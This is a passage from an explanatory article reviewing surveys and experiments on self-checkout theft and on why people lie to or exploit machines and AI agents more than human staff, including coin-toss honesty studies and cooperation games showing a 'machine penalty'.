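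A shop can cut theft by fixing its scanners if customers steal because the machine has annoyed them. But if they decide to steal first and blame the machine afterwards, they will find another excuse when the scanners improve. Taylor concedes that it is difficult to tell whether the excuse comes before or after the theft, and asking customers doesn't help much, since both groups would blame the machine.

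### What customers admit

Several companies have asked customers whether they steal. In 2013 the discount website VoucherCodesPro surveyed 2,634 adults, and 19% admitted stealing at a self-checkout. In a survey of 4,952 people by Watchmywallet, another money-saving site, 30% admitted it. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, reports a later American survey by the loan comparison site LendingTree. In that survey 15% of self-checkout users admitted stealing, and 44% of those planned to do it again. The survey also found that 21% of users had taken an item by accident and most of them had not put it right, which fits the Tel Aviv experiment.

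The sponsors wanted publicity, and people who answer surveys on money-saving sites may care more than most about saving money. Taylor could not find out how the two British sites chose their samples. Some respondents will have hidden a theft, and others may have boasted of one. VoucherCodesPro also claimed that shoppers were stealing £1.6 billion of goods a year, an average of £15 a month each. Those figures imply nearly nine million thieves, so the company seems to have applied its 19% to about 47 million people, or almost every adult in Britain.

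Even with an accurate survey of this kind, it would be hard to estimate losses, because they depend on how often people steal. Suppose that 15% of customers steal, taking one €2.50 item each time, and that the average basket is worth €20. The shop loses about 0.02% of its self-checkout sales if they steal on one trip in a hundred, and 1.9% if they steal on every trip. The surveys also don't cover what the same people do at staffed tills, so they can't show whether the machine made any difference.

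### Cheating big companies

Experiments can get closer to the causes because researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant. Martuza (2024), in *Essays in Moral Decisions*, reports eight online experiments, conducted with two colleagues on 5,670 participants, that tested whether people cheat large companies more readily than small ones.

Three of the experiments asked people to imagine buying dress shoes for a wedding, wearing them once and returning them with a false complaint. Three others used real money. Participants guessed a die roll in their heads, saw the result and then said whether they had been right, believing that a particular company would pay the prize. Nobody could tell whether an individual was lying, but only one person in six should guess correctly, so the researchers estimated lying from how far the share of people claiming to be right exceeded that. They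 estimated that 39.0% of participants lied when the sponsor was a big company and 29.3% when it was a small one. Among those who guessed wrong, and so had a reason to lie, the rates work out at about 47% and 35%.

The last two experiments were set at a self-checkout. Participants imagined passing through a town they would probably never visit again and noticing that the machine had charged them $1.89 for an item priced at $18.90. In the first experiment, 78.6% said they would leave without mentioning the error at Colossal Mart, a chain with over 1,000 shops, compared with 55.7% at Lil Mart, a small independent. In the second, the figures were 69.0% and 48.1%. The second experiment also included a medium-sized shop (63.6%) and one of unspecified size (64.9%). Both figures were much closer to the chain's, so people seem to make an exception for small shops more than they single out big ones.

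Across all eight experiments, the average difference was a moderate 0.31 standard deviations, but two found no significant difference. One of these was a die-roll experiment in which the two hotels had nearly the same name, Indigo Hotels and Resorts and Indigo Hotel. When the researchers repeated it with Grand Hotels & Resorts and Little Hotel Parkside, the difference was large. Another of the small firms was called Mike's Store, so participants may have been responding partly to a friendly name or to the thought of a particular person. The work has not yet been published in a journal. Martuza (2026) lists it as a preprint invited for revision.

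Participants rated the big companies as less vulnerable and less moral, which matches the excuses about injury and victims. *Big Is Bad* (Freund, Flynn and O'Connor, 2024) also found that people associate a company's ethics with its size, based on nine experiments with 4,796 people.

None of this directly explains why losses rise when cashiers go, because a supermarket chain is the same size with or without them. Both shops in the imagined town had self-checkouts, and the researchers varied only the size of the company. Size helps to explain the rise only if customers feel they are dealing with a person when a cashier serves them and with a corporation when they use a machine.

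There is some support for the idea that people steal more readily from a company than from a person. In *The plurality effect*, Diekmann, Huang and colleagues found in a series of experiments with 2,376 people that participants were more dishonest towards groups than towards individuals. But the experiments didn't involve tills, and customers who steal at a staffed till may already know they are taking from the company, not the cashier.

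### New thieves or old ones

Losses can rise after a shop installs self-checkouts even if nobody new starts to steal. Customers scanning their own goods make honest mistakes, as cashiers did before them, and people who already stole may steal more. Taylor argues that the machines have also created new thieves. Taylor thinks total theft has risen, which would not have happened if existing thieves had merely changed their methods. But theft could also have risen because the same thieves are taking more.

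The goods stolen are better evidence of motive, and they suggest that people were stealing food to eat at home. Of those who admitted stealing in the VoucherCodesPro survey, 67% had taken fruit and vegetables and 41% had taken bakery goods. Taylor points out that these are poor choices for resale, which is the usual aim of professional thieves.

In 1964, 28 years before the first self-checkout, the criminologist Mary Cameron divided shoplifters into professional "boosters" and amateur "snitches", who took cheap things for their own use. She observed that pilferers generally don't think of themselves as thieves. This is close to Taylor's description of swipers, and some of today's swipers may be the same kind of amateur shoplifter using an easier method.

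Self-checkout could still lead new customers to steal through accidents. A customer might miss an item by mistake, find that nothing happens and do it again on purpose. In the choice model, a small change in perceived risk might be enough. Suppose a customer expects a 5% chance of a challenge that would cost them €40, and values their own discomfort at 50 cents. The expected cost of taking the €2.50 cheese is then €2.50, the same as its price. If the 5% rests on something like one challenge in 20 tries, a single unnoticed mistake makes it one in 21. The expected cost falls to about €2.40, and the customer now takes the cheese.

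Taylor supports this account with the VoucherCodesPro survey, saying that 57% of those who admitted theft first stole by accident or because an item wouldn't scan. The survey's breakdown of answers shows that accidents were much less common than this suggests. Of the roughly 500 people who admitted theft, 57% (about 285) gave up trying to scan an item that wouldn't register, and only 6% (about 30) said they hadn't realised at the time that an item hadn't scanned. Most of the first group must have known when they bagged the item that they hadn't paid for it.

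## Experiments on lying to a machine and lying to a person

Researchers can test whether groups of people lie more or less to a machine than to a person by giving everyone the same chance to lie for money and changing only whether a machine or a person receives the report. Shop records and surveys cannot show whether a customer who cheated a machine would also have cheated a cashier.

The standard method is the one behind Martuza's die-roll experiments, in which participants report a private random result that sets their pay, and lying shows only in the group's average. Take a coin toss that pays if it lands on the winning side. Let m be the share of losing tosses that people report as wins, and assume that nobody reports a win as a loss. All the winning tosses, which are half the total, appear in the reports as wins, along with a share m of the losing half. The reported share of wins is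 then

p = 0.5 + 0.5m,

and so m = 2p − 1. A group that reports 60% wins has passed off 20% of its losses as wins. The average alone doesn't show whether a fifth of the group lied about every loss or everyone lied about a fifth of them.

### Calls, forms and a recorded voice

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022) reports two coin-toss experiments with 848 people, recruited through two universities in Zurich. The first experiment had 468 participants and ran in two rounds, in late 2013 and a year later. An experimenter greeted each participant on Skype. The participant then tossed a coin ten times at home, with nobody watching, and wrote down the results. Each winning toss paid 2 Swiss francs (about $2), so an honest participant could expect 10 francs and one who lied about every loss would get 20.

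Participants knew before they started tossing how they would report. Some read out their results to the experimenter in a voice call without video, others typed them to the experimenter in a chat, and a third group filled in an online form. In the second round, some participants rang an automated line that prompted them with recordings of the experimenters' voices. In every group, participants reported each toss as "heads" or "tails", and the experimenters promised not to ask any questions about the results. The experimenters knew every participant's name, so people who reported to a machine were no more anonymous than those who reported to a person.

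| How participants reported | Wins reported | Losses passed off as wins |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call to a person | 53.5%, then 54.0% | 7.0%, then 8.0% |
| Typed chat with a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Automated voice line | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 62.0%, then 61.3% | 24.0%, then 22.6% |

The paper's main result, that people cheat about three times more with a machine, comes from comparing forms (23.4% over both rounds) with calls (7.6%). Those groups differed in whether they typed or spoke, as well as in whether they dealt with a machine or a person. When both groups typed, cheating was twice as common with the form as with the person, and when both groups spoke, it was two and a half times as common with the recording. These ratios are imprecise because cheating was rare on calls. In the first round, the 95% confidence interval for callers runs from 0% to 14%. The difference between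 forms and calls is more certain, since the second round almost exactly reproduced the first. Form users collected about 1.60 francs more per person than callers did.

Participants who heard the recorded voice cheated about as much as those who filled in a form, even though they heard the same experimenters as the callers did.

### Experiments that found no gap

Two earlier experiments, by Abeler and colleagues and by Conrads and Lotz, found no significant difference between reports by telephone and by computer. Cohn and colleagues object that both experiments changed the medium and the presence of a human at the same time. But their own comparison of calls with forms also changed both and found a large gap, so the objection doesn't explain the earlier results. *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (2025), a paper from Paderborn University in Germany, points out that Abeler's participants barely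 cheated. That is a likelier explanation for Abeler's result, because a human listener would have had little cheating to prevent.

In Biener and Waeber's *Would I lie to you?* (2024), participants reported a private random draw to either a chatbot or a person. They were more honest with the person when that person showed signs of agency, the capacity to act on one's own intentions. But people who used an ordinary online form were as honest as those who chatted with a human, whereas in Zurich the form had produced the most cheating. If the Zurich result holds, a company that replaces its online claims form with a simple chatbot should see little difference in honesty, but Biener and Waeber's result suggests that customers could become less honest.

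Other evidence suggests that people lie more in person. In a diary study by Hancock and colleagues, which Cohn and colleagues cite, people reported being twice as likely to lie in a face-to-face conversation as in an email. But many everyday lies are meant to spare someone's feelings or to impress them, and people have little reason to tell those to a machine, so the diaries are a poor guide to lying for money.

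### Who chooses the machine

In their second experiment, Cohn and colleagues let people choose how to report. They asked 380 new participants to toss a coin ten times and enter the results in a form, which gave a rough measure of each person's honesty. The participants then tossed the coin ten more times and chose whether to report those results on a form or in a call with the experimenter a few days later. Overall, 49.5% chose the form, and participants were 3.8 percentage points more likely to choose it for each extra win they had reported in the first set.

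Cohn and colleagues suggest that companies could use this to screen customers by auditing those who avoid human staff, but the link looks too weak for that. If the link is linear, about 46% of people who reported five wins chose the form, compared with 65% of those who reported all ten. A company that audited everyone who used the form would check nearly half of its honest customers. The true link is probably somewhat stronger, because some honest participants won eight or nine tosses by luck and so looked like cheats.

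Only 88 people made their second report. Those who had chosen the form reported 65.9% wins and those who had chosen the call 59.7%, which works out at 32% and 19% of losses passed off as wins. The gap may reflect both dishonest people choosing the form and the form making people less honest. The same problem affects any comparison between a shop's self-checkouts and its staffed tills. If thieves prefer the self-checkout, some of the losses there would have happened at a staffed till if the shop had no machines.

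### Three possible causes

In the choice model, a person at the till could raise either the risk of a challenge, pF, or the discomfort, s, which includes guilt and image cost. The risk, the guilt and the image cost each need a separate test.

| Cause | What it depends on | What a test should change |
|---|---|---|
| Image cost | Who learns of the act, and what they might think | The listener |
| Guilt | Who is wronged | The victim |
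| Risk of detection | How likely and how costly it is to be caught | The checks |

### Image cost

The coin experiment is a fairly good test of whether people lie less when they care how they look to another person, because the other conditions were the same. The money for every lie came from the research budget, whether participants lied to a person or a machine, and in neither case could anyone prove that they had lied.

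The size of the lies also fits. If everyone reported ten tosses honestly, 5.5% of people would report eight or more wins. Among participants who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed that many, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which arouse little suspicion, were about equally common in both groups, at roughly 42%, compared with the 32% expected from honest reports. People reporting to a person were still willing to add a win or two, but few claimed a suspiciously high number.

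Cohn and colleagues then described the experiment to 156 people online and asked them to imagine taking part. Respondents expected to care much less about the experimenter's opinion when reporting to the recorded voice than to a person, by about 1.5 standard deviations. Differences in how strongly they felt that another person was present accounted for 88% of that gap. They also predicted that participants would report 7.3 wins to the recording and 5.9 to the person. The real averages were 6.0 and 5.4, so respondents got the direction right but expected more than twice the real gap. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on imagined encounters.

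*No one is watching* (Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, 2026) relies entirely on hypothetical scenarios. In a pilot study, 94 British adults estimated how much an airline passenger would claim for lost luggage worth £500 if claims of up to £1,500 needed no proof. Their average estimate was £726 if an employee handled the claim and £807 if an AI did. In later experiments, participants imagined that a chat agent had mistakenly given them an extra £200 off a laptop. They felt less judged when the agent was a chatbot than when it was an employee called Alex, and said they were more inclined to keep the money (an average of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.7).

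Espartel and colleagues also tried to make people feel judged by the chatbot. Before reading about the laptop, half of the 196 participants in their last experiment wrote about a time when they had worried about someone's opinion of them. This did not change how judged they felt by the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on intentions was also weaker in this experiment (p = 0.07), and when participants made a hypothetical choice between keeping the £200 and reporting the mistake, their choices did not differ significantly between the chatbot and the employee.

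Shoppers also avoid cashiers for reasons unrelated to theft. According to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Consumers prefer self-checkout when buying stigmatized products, study shows*, researchers analysed sales from 2008 to 2011 at an American grocery chain that was introducing self-checkouts. Customers bought 19% of all items at the machines, but 42% of condoms and 43% of pregnancy tests. The preference remained after the researchers allowed for other features of the shopping trip, such as a large basket or loose produce that needed weighing.

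Using a cashier was also 100 seconds faster on average, so some customers gave up time for privacy. Sales of condoms and treatments for bowel problems and yeast infections rose once shops had self-checkouts, so some customers had apparently not been buying these things to avoid showing them to a cashier. Sales of period products did not rise, and the university suggests that people can go without some products but not others. Embarrassment about a pregnancy test isn't the same as fear of looking like a thief, and a cashier who sees the test learns something true about the customer. But the sales figures show that a stranger's opinion affects what ordinary shoppers do at a real till, even when they have done nothing wrong.

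### Guilt

A customer who steals when no one can see may still feel guilty about whoever bears the loss. In *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that people were more likely to behave unethically towards AI systems and robots than towards human staff, and argued that this was because people expected to feel less guilty when dealing with a machine. Giving the machine humanlike features reduced the unethical behaviour. Kim and colleagues also tested whether the difference arose because people thought the machine was less warm, less competent or worse at detecting cheats, and ruled out all three explanations.

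Asking people how they would feel makes it hard to separate guilt from worry about their image, because people who expect to feel guilty will often expect others to think badly of them too. Espartel and colleagues list eight earlier studies of unethical behaviour towards machines and AI in shops and services. Four examined expected guilt as the cause, while the others looked at social judgement, perceived risk and empathy, moral disengagement, or social pressure and monitoring. Researchers who measure only one of these may attribute the effects of the others to it.

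The study by Espartel and colleagues has the same problem. They say in their abstract that social judgement explains the effect better than anticipatory guilt does, but the experiments they describe measured entitlement and moral disengagement as rival causes and did not measure guilt. They also suggest that feeling judged may cause guilt, in which case the two explanations would not conflict.

The laptop scenario also changes who might be harmed, as well as who is listening. The discount was either Alex's mistake or the chatbot's, and Alex had apologised and helped the customer personally. A customer might return £200 to keep Alex out of trouble, even if they don't care what Alex thinks of them. Or they might stay silent to protect Alex, if reporting the error would draw a manager's attention to it.

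A direct test would change who bears the loss from a lie while keeping the listener the same. Martuza's experiments with big and small companies came close to this. In a supermarket, though, the owner pays for stolen cheese whether or not there is a cashier.

The cashier may also be a victim simply by being deceived. A customer could feel bad about lying even to a cashier who loses nothing and never suspects. The coin experiment can't fully separate this guilt from concern about image, because the person who heard the lie might also have thought badly of the liar. The size of the lies suggests that image matters more, though, since claiming six wins instead of five is as much a deception as claiming ten but much less likely to make the listener suspicious.

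### The risk of being caught

Participants in the coin experiment couldn't be caught, but some may have thought they could. If they cheated less with a person because they feared losing their payment, a human listener should have reduced cheating most among the most cautious participants. Cohn and colleagues found that people who described themselves as avoiding risks cheated about as much as everyone else, and that a human listener had no significantly larger effect on them. This comparison relies on a single survey question about willingness to take risks, so it would miss people who are bold in general but nervous about being accused of lying.

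In one of their laptop experiments, Espartel and colleagues varied the risk of getting caught by telling half of the 241 participants that the company would never notice the error and the other half that it often audited discounts. If people were more willing to keep the money from a chatbot because they thought it less likely to catch them, the gap between chatbot and employee should have been smaller among those told about audits. The gap did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.95).

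In a more complicated analysis, the part of the effect explained by feeling judged was strongest among people who cared little about being moral and thought the company wouldn't notice, though this result only just reached statistical significance. The published figures for this experiment also contain an error somewhere. The chatbot group's reported average of 6.56 and standard deviation of 2.53 are impossible together on the seven-point scale the paper describes.

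The Paderborn experiment in *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* used real money and a real chance of punishment. Each of 170 students drew a card numbered from one to six and privately reported the number. One student per session won €15 for each point reported, subject to a check. The researchers had secretly made 95 of the 100 cards twos, so they could tell who had lied.

The chance that anyone would look at the winner's card was one in ten for each point reported. If the card didn't match, a second lottery decided whether to punish the lie, and it let small lies pass more often than large ones. A winner who drew a and reported a higher number r therefore faced punishment with chance

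(r/10) × ((r − a)/r) = (r − a)/10.

Punishment cut the prize to €7.50 for each point on the real card. A winner with a two would receive €30 for telling the truth. Reporting a six instead would bring a 60% chance of €90 and a 40% chance of €15, or €60 on average, so anyone who didn't mind the risk would earn the most on average by lying as much as possible.

A person would run the lotteries for some students, and an algorithm would run them for others. Some students knew these rules, while others knew only that a person or a machine would decide whether to check and whether to punish.

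| Who ran the check | Rules | Students who lied | Average number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Known | 48% | 3.06 |
| Algorithm | Known | 49% | 3.17 |
| Person | Hidden | 40% | 3.21 |
| Algorithm | Hidden | 58% | 4.16 |

When students knew the rules, whether a person or an algorithm ran the check made almost no difference. When the rules were hidden, liars exaggerated 0.7 points more with the algorithm than with the person, and 18 of the 38 students who faced the algorithm reported a six. The share of students who lied did not differ significantly between the four groups.

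Concern about image alone can't explain this pattern, because a human checker could think badly of a liar whether or not the liar knew the odds. Students who knew the odds may have treated the task as a gamble and stopped thinking about who was checking. Students who didn't know them may have guessed that an algorithm was easier to fool. The researchers didn't ask students how likely they thought they were to be caught, so hiding the rules could have affected lying by changing either the perceived risk or students' concern about their image.

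The result is also fragile, since the comparison under hidden rules involves 17 liars in one group and 22 in the other, with a p-value of 0.044. A person looked at the card in every condition, even when the algorithm ran the lotteries, which would have reduced any difference in how much participants worried about looking dishonest.

The evidence for concern about image is stronger than the evidence for guilt or perceived risk. Cohn and colleagues varied whether people reported to a person or a machine, kept the victim and the real risk of being caught the same, and paid people according to what they reported. The evidence for guilt is mainly what people say they would feel. Perceived risk doesn't explain the gap in the coin experiment, but it could still matter in shops, because every shop has some checks and the experiment had none.

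### Contact with staff outside the laboratory

The Tel Aviv delivery experiment found a large gap in honesty between app users and customers who had come into the shop. None of them knew they were in a study. Customers in both groups had to telephone the shop to report a jar of coffee they hadn't paid for, and they could keep it without lying to anyone by saying nothing. Keeping the jar is therefore more like failing to scan an item than making a false refund claim.

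All three causes could have contributed. Tobol and colleagues emphasise embarrassment, a form of image cost, but also point out that the jar might be missing from someone else's order. The delivery manager could then work out who had it and phone them, so the customer also ran some risk of being found out.

Guilt may have played a part too. For each additional month a woman had been a customer, she was 1.1 percentage points more likely to report the jar, or about 13 points for a year. Tobol and colleagues suggest that loyal customers would have felt guiltier about keeping the jar. But the manager would also know a long-standing customer better, so concern about what the manager thought of her could produce the same result. Customers with larger orders were less likely to report the jar, by about two points for each extra 100 shekels (roughly $30), perhaps because they felt the shop owed them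 something.

Personal contact may also affect whether people repay debts. Cohn and colleagues cite a study by Laudenbach, Pirschel and Siegel of bank customers, who were less likely to default on a loan if a bank employee had phoned them than if they had only received a letter. The data were observational, and besides creating discomfort, a phone call can remind someone to pay or help them arrange payment.

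### How large the difference is across studies

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 146 studies that compared people's responses to humans and to machines that performed equally well. Moral engagement, a group of measures that includes moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt, was 0.38 standard deviations lower with machines. This means that a randomly chosen person dealing with a human would show more moral engagement than a randomly chosen person dealing with a machine about 60% of the time.

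That estimate comes from only eight of the 146 studies and combines feelings of guilt with behaviour, so it doesn't show which cause matters most. The eight studies did agree closely. People also behaved less generously towards machines than towards humans, by 0.65 standard deviations, but trusted the two about equally. Their strategic choices did not differ significantly in economic games, which also involve fairness and bargaining.

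Zhou and colleagues found some signs that imagined encounters exaggerate the differences. When people read about a hypothetical situation, they held machines 0.63 standard deviations less responsible than humans for what happened. In the three studies with a real interaction, the gap was 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. The researchers didn't make this comparison for moral engagement. But much of the work on AI in customer service, including all of Espartel and colleagues' experiments, relies on imagined encounters.

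### Small stakes and scripted machines

The sums in these experiments are small. A coin toss in Zurich was worth 2 francs, close to the €2.50 value of the average missed scan, so the stakes are about right for studying opportunism at a self-checkout. The experiments are a poor guide to how people behave when claiming a refund on a £1,000 laptop. The Paderborn prize was up to €90, but only about one student in 17 won it, so for a student who drew a two, the chance to report a six was worth less than €2 on average.

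Cheating in a coin-toss task also isn't a crime, and participants knew that nobody would accuse them, which a shoplifter can't be sure of. The task does have some connection with behaviour elsewhere. Cohn and colleagues cite studies in which people who cheated more at it, or at variations of it, were also more likely to dodge fares on public transport or misbehave at school. But it measures a single decision by someone new to the situation, while a customer who uses the same till or chatbot every week has time to learn what it fails to detect.

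The machines were also much simpler than an AI service agent. The recorded voice in Zurich asked for heads or tails and accepted any answer. It could not hesitate, ask for proof or point out that ten wins in a row is unlikely. The experiment showed that a human voice isn't enough to keep people honest, but it didn't test how people would behave with a machine that seemed to detect lies.

People may cheat less when a machine shows signs of awareness or agency. *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* cites two experiments in which people cheated less beside a robot or digital avatar that seemed aware of what was going on than when they were alone, even though it could not intervene. *Man vs. Machine*, an earlier working paper by Biener and Waeber (2020), likewise found the least honesty with a chatbot that could show no agency. In their later paper, however, signs of agency made people more honest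 with a human but not with the chatbot.

An AI service agent can also ask a customer to explain a claim, which the experimenters in Zurich had promised not to do. Each question could increase a dishonest customer's risk of being caught and would force them to lie again. None of these experiments tested whether people find this repeated lying as uncomfortable with a machine as with a person, or whether they would avoid the discomfort by having their own AI answer.

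## Whether people exploit machine partners in cooperation and bargaining

In the coin-toss experiments, the person or machine only recorded what participants reported. An AI service agent can also be generous, for instance by offering a refund without asking for proof, and the customer decides whether to take advantage of that. Researchers study this decision with economic games, in which each player's payment depends on the choices of all the players.

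The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used these payoffs, in points worth two US cents each:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You 70, partner 70 | You 0, partner 100 |
| **You defect** | You 100, partner 0 | You 30, partner 30 |

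In this prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 30 points more by defecting, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, they get 30 points each instead of the 70 each they would get by cooperating. Many people cooperate even with a stranger they will never meet again. They tend to cooperate less when they believe the partner is a machine, a difference researchers call the machine penalty.

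### Distrust or exploitation

A player might defect against a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and want the 100 points. Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people to find out which. They asked participants to make a choice and predict their partner's, and programmed the AI to choose as earlier human players had.

The clearest test was the Trust game. The first player can stop the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player then either gives both 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so distrust can't be a reason to defect.

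| | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human in every game. But second players in the Trust game were less than half as likely to share with the AI as with a human. They gained 60 cents by taking everything, which cost the AI $1.40.

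In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate was 49% with a human and 36% with an AI. Distrust may explain a small part of this gap, since slightly fewer people expected the AI to cooperate, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. If only people's expectations had differed, cooperation would have fallen to 45%. The rest of the drop, about two-thirds of it, came from people treating the AI worse than a human from whom they expected the same behavior.

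The Stag Hunt game tests whether people want to beat machines. A player whose partner cooperates earns 100 points by cooperating too, but only 50 by defecting, which leaves the partner with nothing. Someone who cared most about finishing ahead would defect. People did not cooperate significantly less with the AI than with humans, so few seem willing to give up points to beat a machine.

Karpus and colleagues also designed a game in which the partner does the player a favour but can't gain from it. The player then either splits four stars, which work like dollars, evenly with the partner or keeps them all. Among players with a human partner, 43% shared, compared with 22% of those with an AI partner. Players who kept everything also felt less guilty if their partner was an AI.

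These results support the conclusion that people knowingly exploit cooperative machines, at least among the online workers who took part. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, later found that the behaviour does not occur everywhere. If people treat machines and humans differently only in games where players gain by defecting, averaging over many kinds of game would hide the difference. This may explain why the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues found no overall difference in strategic choices.

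### Who bears the loss

People have little reason not to take points from a program if doing so harms nobody, but a shop or airline loses money when customers exploit its AI. Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust and Chicken games and told half the participants that the AI was earning money for the institution it represented. People still exploited it in the Trust game. They cooperated more in Chicken than in the original experiment, but Karpus and colleagues attributed this partly to a general aversion to risk during the pandemic.

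Bargaining experiments have tested whether it helps if the machine represents a person. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) analysed 2,234 Americans who bargained online in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points, whose value shrank as time passed. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Every player was human, but their opponents' screens labelled some of them as AI. Players didn't know their own label, so those labelled AI had no reason to bargain differently.

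In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.73 a round and those labelled human earned £0.88, a difference of about 18%. When a player labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled AI were also left out of deals slightly more often, but most of the earnings gap came from getting less in the deals they joined. The gap did not shrink noticeably over the ten rounds.

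Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players acted independently and others that they were deciding for people who had delegated to them. The gap was £0.16 when the AI players were described as independent and £0.15 when they were described as delegates. There was little sign that having a person behind the AI helped, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

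In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), participants took turns making offers with another person or with an agent based on GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. When the agent's earnings could go to another participant, people were more willing to accept unfair offers from it and reached agreement sooner. A fellow participant may have seemed more real to them than an absent person who had delegated the bargaining. If so, a company would gain little by telling customers that its chatbot represents the firm, and might gain more by showing them which person would lose out.

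The machine penalty can also disappear when people and machines share a pool of money. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played in groups of three humans and one bot, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among all four. One version of the bot always gave everything, another gave nothing, and a third matched the group's previous average.

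Players' contributions depended mainly on what they and the group had given in the previous round. The bot's label made no significant difference, and a test the researchers added after planning the study indicated that any effect on contributions was under five tokens. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that this is because players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the AI had given or respond to it individually. In the bargaining game, by contrast, the label appeared next to each opponent, so a player could aim a low offer at the AI.

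Another possible reason is that most of the harm from keeping tokens back falls on humans. When a player keeps one token, each of the other three loses 0.375 tokens, and two of those three are people even when the third is an AI. By contrast, a customer alone with a company's chatbot can see no other party.

### Machines that retaliate

Customers who expect to deal with the same service again have more to lose by exploiting it, if the service responds to how they behave. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested this with 234 participants in Britain, most of whom played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so games averaged five rounds.

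Suppose a player is deciding whether to defect from the first round onwards. The result depends on how the partner reacts:

| Partner's rule | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates whatever happens | 5 × 30 = 150 | 5 × 37 = 185 |
| Defects for good once the player has defected | 5 × 30 = 150 | 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 |

Repetition alone doesn't deter anyone. It makes exploitation more profitable if the partner never retaliates, and unprofitable if it does.

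GPT-5.2 was much closer to the second rule. It nearly always opened by cooperating, and when participants couldn't chat with it, it almost always punished a defection, usually until the game ended. These participants still cooperated in only 49% of rounds, and about 40% of them played as if they had decided to always defect. The human defected first in 99.6% of the cases where cooperation broke down. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, which suggests that some people learned that defecting didn't benefit them.

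Once participants could chat with their partners, they did not cooperate less with an AI than with another human. A single chat with the AI before each game raised cooperation to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. Participants who chatted with another human before every round cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, although the difference had faded by the last three games.

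Anwar and Georgalos did not test human pairs who couldn't talk, so the experiment can't show whether chatting removed a penalty or there never was one. They also ran the two AI chat groups in Lancaster and the other two groups in Birmingham, so both main comparisons are also between different sets of students. That difference is unlikely to explain a 35-point jump, but it could explain some of the eight points.

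In an older experiment with repeated play by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, however, bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost that advantage when participants learned they were playing with bots, according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026).

### Rewards and punishments

When people retaliate against one member of a group by withdrawing cooperation, they also hurt members who did nothing wrong. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, let players respond to one another individually. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a common-pool game in groups of four. All the players were human, but some were told that their three partners were machines. The machine penalty here is how many fewer tokens those players contributed per round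 than the others.

| What players could do after each round | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward other players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish other players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions whether participants thought their partners were humans or machines, so the gap between the two remained. It closed only when rewards and punishments were combined.

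Makovi and colleagues suggest a reason, which they worked out after seeing the data. When players could only reward each other, people whose supposed machine partners had rewarded them two or three times tended to give less in the next round, as if checking how little they could give and still get the reward. People with human partners kept their contributions steady. When the machines could also punish, this testing stopped. Players punished one another in only about 4% of possible cases, so most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of punishment.

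The evidence that the combination works better than punishment alone is weaker than it looks in the table, because the two confidence intervals overlap. The gap between contributions to supposed machines and supposed humans also seems to have closed because both changed. Compared with having only one of the two tools, having both raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens and lowered contributions to supposed humans by about one, although the fall could be due to chance.

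Some of the groups that saw only the total were told that just one or two of the partners were machines, and they contributed no less than all-human groups. This fits the result from Mutzner and colleagues, and the idea that people withhold less when other people would share the loss.

### Generous, selfish and fair machines

Companies can choose how accommodating to make an AI service agent. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, compared three versions of GPT-4 as partners in a prisoner's dilemma. They told the cooperative version to care about its partner's payoff and help its partner, the selfish version to care only about its own payoff, and the fair version to value both payoffs but put its own first.

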